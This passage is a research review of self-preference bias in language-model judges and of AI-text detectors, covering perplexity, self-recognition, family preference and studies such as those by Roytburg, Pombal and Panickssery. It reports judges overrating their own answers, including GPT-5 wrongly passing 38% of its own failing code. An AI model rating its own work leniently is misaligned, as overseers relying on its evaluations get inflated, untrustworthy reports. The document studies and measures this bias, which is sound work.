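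That accuracy suggests Binoculars found no signal, but its AUROC of 0.217 suggests a fairly strong one in the wrong direction, since reversing the ranking would give 0.783. An AUROC of 0.217 would also result if the calculation had treated high scores as the sign of a machine, because Binoculars gives machine text low scores. If the reversal is real, the choice of generator may explain it. Most of the machine text came from Bloomz, an older open model, whereas Hans and colleagues had good results with ChatGPT's texts from M4. The experiment is a good reason to check a threshold before using it on a new generator, but it doesn't show that the likelihood gap has disappeared.

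Researchers are still developing probability-based methods. *SPADE* (2026) tests Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT with newer Llama and Qwen models, along with NTS, which compares a text's scores at high and low temperatures. GPTZero and Pangram, two leading commercial detectors, are instead neural networks trained on examples of human and machine writing, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026).

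General-purpose models can now match specialised detectors without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a document and asked who wrote it. The models answered in words, with no perplexity threshold. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 human-written English texts, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

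### Why human text sets off false alarms

Any detector that relies on probability has trouble with predictable human writing, such as text that appears many times in the training data. Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on 11 famous texts, and it attributed three to a machine, including the US Constitution and the "I have a dream" speech. Dividing by cross-perplexity helps in some cases. Bob Dylan's "Blowin' in the Wind" was far more predictable to Falcon than an unreleased Dylan song, but Binoculars classified both as human.

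Non-native English writers may face false accusations because they tend to use a narrower range of words and sentence structures. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of these essays as machine-written, compared with 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and these had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

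To test the explanation, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays. The essays' perplexity fell, and the share flagged rose to 57%. But the share may have risen partly because ChatGPT had edited them. Better evidence comes from 1,574 papers accepted by a machine learning conference and submitted before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even after controlling for reviewers' ratings. The essay samples were small, though, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2.

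Hans and colleagues responded by testing Binoculars on essays from a website for English learners. It correctly classified 99.67% of them as human, and did equally well on versions with corrected grammar. The low error rate is encouraging, but it can't be compared directly with those of the earlier detectors, which were tested on different essays. Correcting grammar also leaves a limited vocabulary largely intact, so the second result is little evidence for or against the cause that Liang and colleagues proposed.

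Formulaic prose can also mislead trained classifiers. Creanga and Dinu tested a classifier trained on M4, and at its default threshold it flagged 76.3% of human scientific abstracts. At a threshold strict enough to flag none of them, it caught only 1.2% of machine texts. Pangram did far better on human abstracts, wrongly flagging only one of 5,000 in Nakajima and Mizuno's experiments, but it missed most of the rewrites by Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

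### Predictable text and a model's own text

A model's probabilities carry some information about which model wrote a text. Mitchell and colleagues used three models as both writers and scorers, and found that their detector, DetectGPT, worked best when the writer and scorer were the same. Bao and colleagues found that DetectGPT's average AUROC across five writers fell from 0.96 to 0.87 when GPT-Neo scored all the texts instead of each model scoring its own. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a model favours some wordings over others that would work equally well, which leaves an accidental watermark in its text.

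With Fast-DetectGPT, however, using probabilities from the model that generated the text helped only slightly. AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.97 when other models were used instead, so most of what the score detects must be common to many models. Hans and colleagues think this is because language models have similar designs and training data. They describe Binoculars as a test of whether a similar model could have produced the text.

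These experiments compare machine text with human text, so even perfect accuracy would not show that a model can recognise its own writing. To test that, one model would have to score its own texts and equally good texts by other models, all written from the same prompts with similar sampling settings. Otherwise it might assign the highest probability to text from whichever model chose the most predictable words.

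A text's words can reveal more about its author than a single average does. Nakajima and Mizuno trained a detector on each model version's rewrites, and it usually caught nearly all of that version's other rewrites. The detector trained on GPT-4o also caught 99.5% of rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, but the one trained on GPT-4 caught only 0.2% of rewrites by GPT-5.4. Detection carried over less well between versions whose vocabularies differed more. Similarity depended more on a model's generation than on the company that made it.

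Desai and colleagues found that current models can often also name the company whose model wrote a text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though the models tested usually mistook text by the Chinese model Kimi K3 for Claude's. This ability seems to depend little on models recognising their own writing. When Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rated how machine-like their own and each other's stories were, both rated GPT-6.1 Sol's as more machine-like.

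A probability score measures how predictable a text is to the model doing the scoring. A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, but so is much of what other models write and some of what people write. Low perplexity therefore doesn't prove that the scoring model wrote the text. The US Constitution, for example, has low perplexity under Falcon.

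## How far judges overrate their own answers

Direct tests of the grades show that many judges overrate their own answers, though usually by much less than early measurements suggested, and that some underrate them. These tests are needed because the likelihood gap doesn't show whether a judge grades its own answers too highly.

The early measurements confused bias with quality, since a strong model's own answer often deserves to win.

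### Subtracting what the answers deserve

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, express the problem as a formula for the probability that a judge picks its own answer over another model's:

P(own answer wins) = σ(δ + b)

Here δ is how much better the judge's answer really is than the other model's, b is the judge's bias towards its own answer, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The win rate alone can't distinguish an unbiased judge whose answers are better by 1 unit from a judge with a bias of 1 whose answers are no better, because both pick their own answers 73% of the time.

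Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the win rate that an unbiased judge would give, which leaves the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ). They approximate the unbiased judge by combining the votes of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and call the results gold judgments. In one comparison on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B's. The gold judgments gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so Qwen had underrated them even though it preferred them more than half the time. Llama gave its own answers 50.0%, while the gold judgments gave them 45.5%, so Llama had overrated them.

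The gold judgments agreed with human annotators on 74% of a sample of comparisons, so differences of two or three points don't mean much. The scores also depend on how evenly matched the models are. A bias of 0.5 adds 8.7 percentage points to the win rate when the judge's answers are better by 1 unit, but only 1.8 points when they are better by 3 units.

A larger problem is that a judge who can't tell good answers from bad ones may look biased. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the measured bias into two parts:

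measured bias = (1 − a)·w − a·m

In this formula, a is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better, w is how often the judge picks its own answer when it is worse, and m is how often it rejects its own answer when it is better. For a judge that chooses at random, w and m are both 0.5, so the measured bias is 0.5 − a. Such a judge appears to overrate its own answers by 30 points if they are better in 20% of comparisons, and to underrate them by 30 points if they are better in 80%.

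This probably explains much of the link that Chen and colleagues found between size and bias. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, had a bias score of 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. A judge that chose between two answers at random would also score about 42 if its own answers deserved to win 8% of the time.

The same problem affects both of their remedies. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the answers of two pretrained Llama models in a single style. The smaller model's bias score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, but the win rate it gave its own answers hardly changed, from 49.5% to 49.8%. The score fell because the rewritten answers were more evenly matched according to the gold judgments. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same data also lowered their scores. Llama's fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points, mainly because the gold win rate for its answers rose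 from 33.9% to 43.7%. The win rate it gave its own answers went from 44.4% to 45.8%.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses tasks with checkable answers to separate legitimate self-preference, where the judge's own answer is better, from harmful self-preference, where it is worse. Measuring only harmful self-preference (w in the formula) avoids penalising a judge for preferring its own answer when that answer is better. However, a judge that chose at random would still prefer its own answer in 50% of the cases where it is worse.

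### Comparing one wrong answer with another

Roytburg and colleagues solve this by measuring w twice. They first have a judge compare its own answer with a better one from a reference model. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that is also worse than the reference, and ask the judge again. Since the judge wrote neither answer this time, its votes for the worse one can't be self-preference. Subtracting the second w from the first gives the excess that might be self-preference.

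They applied this test to the experiments of four earlier studies, using 16 judges, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. For mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, they identified wrong answers with an answer key or software tests. For open-ended questions, other language models decided which answers were worse. The table gives some of the results. Each vote share is the average probability that the judge assigned to the inferior answer.

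| Judge and dataset | Votes for its own inferior answer | Votes for another model's | Excess, in points | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 | 324 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU (exam questions) | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 | 2,259 |
| GPT-4, XSum (news summaries) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

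Earlier methods would have counted all of Gemma's 43.5% as bias, but the comparison accounts for almost half of it. Qwen2.5-7B showed no favouritism on QuALITY, because it chose other models' wrong answers more often than its own.

Across the 50 combinations of judge and dataset that exclude the news summaries, the average vote for the judge's own inferior answer is about 39%, and the average excess is about 5 points. Roytburg and colleagues report that poor judging accounts for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Their abstract instead gives 89.6% as the share covered by the statistically significant results, but the individual results support the first description. The figure is an average of percentage reductions, some of which exceed 100% because the excess is negative. Including the news summaries, the excess was positive and statistically significant in 28 of 54 combinations,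 so the high average doesn't mean that every judge is nearly fair.

The correction also reverses the apparent effect of judge size. These are the results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, where the better answer always came from Llama-3.1-70B.

| Judge's parameters | Votes for its own inferior answer | Votes for another model's | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
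| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest judges were close to guessing. Larger ones were better at rejecting inferior answers, but they improved much more on other models' answers than on their own. A developer who replaces a small judge with a large one may therefore get fewer errors overall, but with a larger share of them favouring the judge's own answers.

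An excess could still have a cause other than favouritism. A judge that wrongly picks C on an exam question will vote for an answer of C whoever wrote it. If the replacement answer is B, the test counts this error as self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's, so only the reasoning differed. Averaged over mathematics, code and exam questions, the excess was 13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B. For the other eight judges it was zero or negative.

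This is the best evidence in the study that some large judges favour something about their own text beyond its conclusion. But the exact figures are uncertain, because this check's averages don't quite match the main results even when it uses all the replacements.

The method also can't guarantee that the replacement is equally bad. Two summaries may both be worse than a third, but one may be only slightly worse. This could explain GPT-4's large negative result, since the replacements came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. Overall, the judges and the models that supplied the replacements had similar win rates, which makes a general mismatch in quality less likely.

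*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* recommends having judges reason step by step before they vote. With the corrected measure, this had mixed results. The excess fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU, but rose from −2.8 to 18.4 for Qwen2.5-14B on MATH-500.

### Objective criteria and misleading ratios

A judge can also grade one answer at a time against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. This might leave less room for favouritism, especially if the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this idea with 12 models that served as both writers and judges. They used IFEval, where a program can check instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, where each criterion is a software test that the code should pass. The judges had to decide whether each criterion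 was met without running any code.

Pombal and colleagues compare how often a judge wrongly passes its own failures with how often it wrongly passes failures by models from other families:

ratio = false-pass rate for its own failures / average false-pass rate for unrelated models' failures

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Leniency doesn't count against a judge, because it raises both rates. On LiveCodeBench, eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. On IFEval, 11 had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above it. Objective criteria therefore didn't remove the bias, although it was less severe than when the judges compared two answers directly.

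GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench was 20.15, by far the highest. The table compares it with four others.

| Judge | False passes, own failures | False passes, unrelated models' failures | Ratio | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 36.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 16.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 15.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 19.9 |
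| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | −1.3 |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku passed the same share of their own failures. Their ratios differ so much because GPT-5 almost never passed other models' failures. With a denominator this small, minor changes affect the ratio a lot. If GPT-5 had wrongly passed 3.8% of the other models' failures, its ratio would have halved without any improvement in how it judged its own code.

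A ratio also doesn't show how often false passes occur. GPT-5 failed only 337 of 5,685 tests, and as a judge it wrongly passed 128 of those. This would raise its own benchmark score by 2.3 percentage points, while its false passes would raise an unrelated model's score by an average of 0.4, so its advantage is about 1.8 points. For Claude Haiku, whose ratio is only 1.71, the same calculation gives an advantage of 2.4 points. Both figures ignore correct code that the judges wrongly failed. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on 7 false passes among 32 failures, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53.

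GPT-5's gap on LiveCodeBench, 38% against 1.9%, is too large for small numbers to explain. One possible cause is that a strong coding model's rare bugs are harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that GPT-5 and one other model had both failed. The ratio fell but was still 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B.

This check equalises the difficulty of the test, but the two programs may still fail for different reasons. GPT-5 may have misread the problem when it wrote the code and misread it in the same way when it judged the code. That would be a serious weakness in a judge, but it could happen without any preference for its own writing. Having GPT-5 judge other models' code with the same misunderstanding, for comparison, would help to distinguish repeated misreading from self-preference.

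Results are less consistent when the criteria are subjective. HealthBench contains 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by people, on matters such as accuracy and tone. It has no answer key for new responses, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges from different families as the reference. They compared each judge's scores with this reference, then subtracted the judge's average leniency. Gemma 3 4B still overrated itself by about 11 points out of 100 and GPT-5 by 4.6, which could change the order of closely matched models. Five of the 12 judges, including the two larger Gemma models, underrated themselves by the same measure.

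Scores from a weak judge may bunch together, which raises the scores of poor answers and lowers those of good ones. This probably explains some of Gemma 3 4B's apparent self-preference, since it also underrated GPT-5, the best model in the test, by 12.5 points. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 4B overrated the two Llama models much less than itself, even though their reference scores were lower.

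Pombal and colleagues pooled all the judges in a statistical model of HealthBench and found no clear overall effect of judging one's own answer, because overrating by some judges cancelled out underrating by others. Self-preference was stronger for some subjects, such as emergency referrals, and slightly stronger for criteria describing faults an answer should avoid.

### Keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge

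Another way to control for quality is to have several judges rate the same answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* with eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen.

Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank the eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote which. They compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

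All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. Part of this gap arises because moving one answer up a ranking pushes others down. If every judge moves its own answer up by b places, it moves the other seven down by an average of b/7, so the measured gap is b + b/7, or 8b/7. A gap of 1.22 therefore corresponds to each judge moving its own answer up by about 1.07 places.

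The table compares this measure with two others for five of the judges. The score difference is the gap between a judge's score for its own answers and the other judges' average, on a scale from 0 to 5. The win rate is how often a judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's.

| Judge | Places higher than other judges ranked it | Score difference | Own win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
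| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The win rate is a poor measure of bias here. Claude Opus 5 almost always put its own answer first, but the other judges usually ranked that answer near the top too. Their high rankings also limit how much bias the ranks can show, because an answer that others place second on average can rise by only one place. Qwen 3.5 122B usually ranked its own answer below its competitors', but still higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra seems harsh on its own answer when measured by scores but generous when measured by ranks, probably because it scores more strictly than other judges.

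Ansari and colleagues found a smaller effect, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, when the models ranked simulated conversations with patients. The conversations' length made no clear difference. Removing the scoring criteria from the original task made little difference either.

Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so the only standard of quality is what the other judges decide. If a judge gives credit for a clinical detail that the others miss, and includes it in its own answers, it will appear biased even if it is right. The study shows that judges favour their own answers more than the other judges do, but in some of these cases the judge may be right.

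Hiding the models' names doesn't seem to help much. On 200 of the questions, the effect was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports that labels did change scores when they said whether a selection was the judge's own, without naming a model. Judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them. A model may not reliably connect a product name with itself, which could explain why the names had so little effect.

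In the labels experiment, judges rated selections instead of generated text. Without labels, self-preference disappeared, and judges slightly favoured selections other than their own once quality and strictness were controlled for. This suggests that the preference in blind tests depends on something in the wording or content of generated answers.

### Preference for the judge's model family

Related models may share enough of that wording or content for a judge to favour text from its own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (*Who Judges Matters*, 2026) tested this with models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders, making 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own text.

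Differences in answer quality can easily distort an obvious measure of bias, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three. In the study, this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality across the four families. Qwen's answers were the best, and the Qwen judge appeared to favour its family by 16.0 points. Yi's answers were the worst, and the Yi judge appeared to have almost no bias, at −0.4.

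Awuni and colleagues instead keep the answers fixed and compare the judges. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Each family therefore gained 7.6 points from a related judge. Gemma gained 8.4 and Llama 3.4, for an overall average of 6.7.

The effect remained when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human preferences on 248 of the comparisons. A difference in quality is therefore a less likely explanation, although the two annotators agreed on only about two-thirds of the items they labelled.

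Inconsistent judging may hide some of the effect. In 55.4% of cases, a judge chose a different winner when the answers swapped places. Awuni and colleagues count these as ties, which removes any preference for the first answer but also any family preference in those cases. The family advantage was 21.1 points among the consistent verdicts, but this isn't a better estimate for judges in general, because some judges were consistent far more often than others.

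The judges could also predict answers from models in their own family more easily, with an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, compared with −1.38 for other families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Predictability and family preference are closely associated, but the analysis can't establish that one causes the other. The same feature, such as a familiar way of organising an explanation, might make an answer both easier to predict and more appealing.

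## Whether low perplexity causes the higher ratings

Judges may overrate their own answers because they overrate any text that is predictable to them, as their own usually is. If this familiarity hypothesis is correct, a judge would overrate any other answer with the same perplexity just as much, whether a model or a person wrote it.

A correlation between low perplexity and high ratings doesn't show that one causes the other, since better answers may also be more predictable. For low perplexity to explain self-preference, judges would have to rate predictable text higher than its quality deserves, and this excess would have to account for the higher ratings they give their own text.

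### Judges' errors on predictable text

To check whether judges overrate likely text, Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, compared the likelihood of a text with the judge's error in scoring it:

likelihood bias = ρ(log q(y | x), judge's score − human score)

Here y is the text and x is the task and input that produced it. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 to 1. A positive value means the judge tends to overrate likely texts and underrate unlikely ones. A judge that scored at random would get a positive value only if people preferred the less likely texts.

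Ohi and colleagues used 2,846 English descriptions of structured data and 4,221 grammatical corrections, all with human scores. For GPT-3.5, the bias was 0.38 on the descriptions and 0.43 on the corrections; for Llama-2-13B, it was 0.17 and 0.21. In the descriptions, it was larger for relevance (0.43 for GPT-3.5) than for fluency (0.26). They suggest that this is because likelihood is a sign of fluency, so people also give likely text higher fluency scores, whereas relevance depends on the input.

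OpenAI did not provide GPT-3.5's likelihoods, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama's for both judges. Llama's likelihoods predicted GPT-3.5's errors about twice as well as they predicted Llama's own. The errors may therefore depend on how predictable a text is to language models in general, rather than on how familiar it is to the judge. Length could also contribute to the measured bias. The formula uses total log-likelihood, which falls with every added token, so a judge that rated short texts higher than people do would appear to have a likelihood bias.

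Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found a similar pattern in SummEval, which contains 16 machine-written summaries for each of 100 news articles. They grouped the summaries by the rating GPT-4 or human experts gave them, then averaged each group's perplexity. These are the results for relevance.

| Rating | Summaries, grouped by GPT-4's rating | Summaries, grouped by experts' rating | Articles, grouped by GPT-4's rating | Articles, grouped by experts' rating |
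|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.42 | 7.53 | 8.51 | 7.94 |
| 2 | 7.53 | 7.14 | 7.79 | 7.53 |
| 3 | 7.33 | 6.73 | 7.90 | 7.67 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.42 | 7.75 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.51 | 6.26 | 6.84 | 7.58 |

Both GPT-4 and the experts gave higher ratings to more predictable summaries, but the range of average perplexity across ratings was more than twice as wide for GPT-4. Stureborg and colleagues call this familiarity bias. Some of the difference may come from how often each rater uses each rating. If experts give most summaries a 5, as they tended to for factual consistency, the average perplexity of those summaries has to be close to the overall average.

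The last two columns point to another explanation. GPT-4 gave its top rating more often to summaries of predictable articles, while the experts' ratings had little to do with the article's perplexity. GPT-4 was supposed to rate the summary, not the article, but it may have had more trouble judging summaries of unusual news. That would be a failure of understanding, which more predictable wording in the summary would not necessarily fix.

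Stureborg and colleagues measured perplexity with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, because they could not get perplexities from GPT-4. The texts in both studies are older than the judge models, so no judge rated its own writing, and neither study could test whether familiarity explains self-preference.

### Perplexity and self-preference on the same answers

Wataoka and colleagues did test this, using 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. They first measured self-preference in eight judges. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed with them in 94.5% of those. People preferred the other answer in 278 comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed in only 42.5%. The difference between the two rates is the bias score, and GPT-4's was the highest of the eight at 0.520. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, two early open chatbots,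 also had clearly positive scores, while three weaker models had slightly negative ones.

The score may exaggerate GPT-4's bias, because its answers won about 88% of the votes and some of the votes against them were probably mistaken. Suppose GPT-4's answers were better 95% of the time and voters picked the wrong answer 8% of the time. GPT-4 would then win about 88% of the votes, as it did. A judge that always picked the better answer would agree with 99.5% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 38% of the votes against it, which gives a bias score of 0.62.

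Wataoka and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to the judge (its perplexity) and grouped the comparisons by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Within each group, they compared how often the judge chose the first answer with how often people did. Four of the six models tested (Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Koala-13B and oasst-pythia-12B) favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, whereas their choices should have followed the human votes if they favoured predictable answers only for being better. The other two, dolly-v2-12B and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7B, did not clearly fit the pattern.

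Wataoka and colleagues then separated comparisons that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. At a given difference in perplexity, the four models that fitted the pattern chose the first answer about equally often in both groups. All the models also assigned lower perplexity to their own answers on average. The researchers conclude that the judges responded to perplexity, regardless of who wrote the answer.

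This is the most direct evidence for the familiarity hypothesis, but it excludes GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because its perplexities were unavailable. GPT-3.5's were also unavailable, so the conclusion rests on older open models. Wataoka and colleagues added newer Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also favoured predictable answers more than people did, but Chatbot Arena's data had no votes on those models' own answers. The added results therefore could not show whether perplexity explained any self-preference in those models.

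Oasst-pythia-12B, one of the four models that fitted the pattern, also casts doubt on the conclusion. It favoured predictable answers more than people did, and its own answers were more predictable to it than others' were, but its self-preference score was slightly negative. A bias towards low perplexity therefore doesn't always produce self-preference, at least by this measure.

Wataoka and colleagues suggest a somewhat different explanation for GPT-4, which is that an advanced model may reward answers that follow its own policies, such as stating its limits before it answers. Asked to list "the blue items", GPT-4 began by pointing out that it couldn't see the user's surroundings. People preferred GPT-3.5's plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. GPT-4 would probably also find such a disclaimer predictable, so perplexity and ratings could be related even if GPT-4 was responding to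 the policy rather than the perplexity. The study can't rule this out, because it sorted answers into bins by perplexity but didn't change an answer's perplexity to see whether its rating changed.

### Self-preference at similar perplexity

Pombal and colleagues looked for self-preference among outputs that were about equally predictable to the judge. They used the nine judges with public weights, because calculating perplexity requires a model's probabilities. For each judge, they divided the outputs of all 12 models into quarters by perplexity and recalculated their ratio of false-pass rates within each quarter. The ratio should fall to 1 if familiarity fully explains self-preference.

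They also asked each judge whether it had written each output, and calculated separate ratios for its own outputs that it recognised and those it did not. The table gives both sets of results. The first column of figures, included for comparison, is a plain average of the nine judges' original ratios, so small differences between it and the other columns mean little.

| Benchmark | All outputs | Most predictable quarter | Own outputs recognised | Own outputs not recognised |
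|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 1.79 | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 1.11 | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

Pombal and colleagues conclude that self-preference remains after controlling for perplexity. The result for code supports this, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.61. On HealthBench the ratio of 1.03 is statistically above 1, but the nine judges showed almost no average self-preference to begin with. On IFEval the ratio dropped below 1, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts, although its interval of 0.89 to 1.03 includes 1.

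The matching was also approximate. A quarter covers a wide range of perplexities, and a judge's own outputs may still be the most predictable ones in it. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs for a useful estimate. For example, one ratio for code was 17.63, with an interval from 0 to 44. Given this experiment, familiarity is unlikely to explain all self-preference in judging code, but it could still explain part of it.

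Length may also matter. Across all 12 judges, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own outputs and 5.32 for the longest quarter. Pombal and colleagues think longer outputs may be harder to evaluate. On HealthBench the increase was much smaller, from 0.96 to 1.10.

Perplexity also does not fully explain a bias unrelated to authorship, which is judges' preference for answers in English. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had judges compare two answers to an exam question, one in English and one in another language. When the question was in English, most judges favoured English answers, whether or not they were correct. Low perplexity might have been the reason, because English is usually more predictable to these models.

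A judge may assign a short exam answer a low probability only because it would have phrased the answer differently. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's usual style, then measured perplexity only on the tokens that carried the answer. In M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained for judging, the correlation between preference and the difference in log-perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in the judge's preferences. Adding the answer's language to the statistical model explained more of the variation, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

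These correlations are weaker evidence against perplexity as a cause than they seem. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements are noisy, which would make perplexity look less important than it is. The noise could be worst for languages like Yoruba, because models often split words in these languages into many small pieces, and the later pieces of a word can be easy to predict even if the word is unfamiliar. On the other hand, a judge that can identify the right answer should both assign it a higher probability and choose it, so some of the correlation probably comes from sound judgment. The judges had written none of the answers, so the study doesn't directly test self-preference.

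### Recognition as an alternative explanation

A judge might instead rate its own text higher because it recognises the text as its own. To test this, Panickssery and colleagues used summaries that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had written of 2,000 news articles. GPT-4 correctly picked out its own summary from a pair 73.5% of the time. The other two models were less accurate, and Llama 2 could reliably distinguish its summaries only from human ones.

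Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using examples based on 500 articles, and accuracy rose above 90%. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them. The relationship was roughly linear, and it held when they trained a model on one collection of news articles and tested it on another.

Since any training might have changed the models' preferences, the researchers also trained versions to compare summaries by length, number of vowels or readability, to answer at random, or to always answer "1". These versions fell on the same line relating self-recognition to self-preference. So the two move together under several kinds of training, but a third factor could be changing both.

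They also considered whether the models recognised their own summaries because those summaries were better, which would make the preference legitimate. If so, training the models to recognise their own summaries might have improved the summaries they wrote. But the judges slightly preferred summaries from before the training, giving the newer ones an average score of 0.46, where 0.5 means no preference.

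A serious objection to the training experiment is that the two tasks look almost the same. In both, the model sees an article and two summaries and answers "1" or "2". Training it to give the number of its own summary could teach it to give that number whatever the question. The control tasks don't rule this out, because none of them rewarded the model for choosing its own summary.

The models also answered inconsistently. Before training, Llama 2 reversed its preference in 89% of comparisons when the summaries were swapped, and GPT-3.5 did so in 58%. Panickssery and colleagues averaged the models' confidence over both orders, so the scores for these two models often reflect small differences in confidence rather than stable choices. They acknowledge that they have not proved that recognition causes the preference, and that they did not control for summary quality.

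When shown one summary at a time and asked whether it had written it, GPT-4 nearly always answered no, even when it had. It still tended to rate its own summaries higher. This also complicates the explanation, because if recognition was responsible for the higher ratings, it must have affected them without showing up in GPT-4's answers about authorship.

The recognition results from Pombal and colleagues are similarly ambiguous. On code, judges were much more lenient towards failures they recognised as their own (1.88) than towards those they didn't (0.72). But recognition may not cause this leniency, because code that seems typical to a judge might look like its own work and also contain mistakes it tends to miss. A judge could also recognise its own text by its low perplexity, in which case comparing outputs of similar perplexity would remove some of the effect of recognition too.

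### Telling the judge who wrote the text

Swapping the labels on two texts changes their apparent authors without changing their wording. Panickssery and colleagues labelled the two summaries in each pair with their sources, then swapped the labels. On one collection of news articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary that now had their own name on it. On the other collection, and for Llama 2, the labels made no clear difference.

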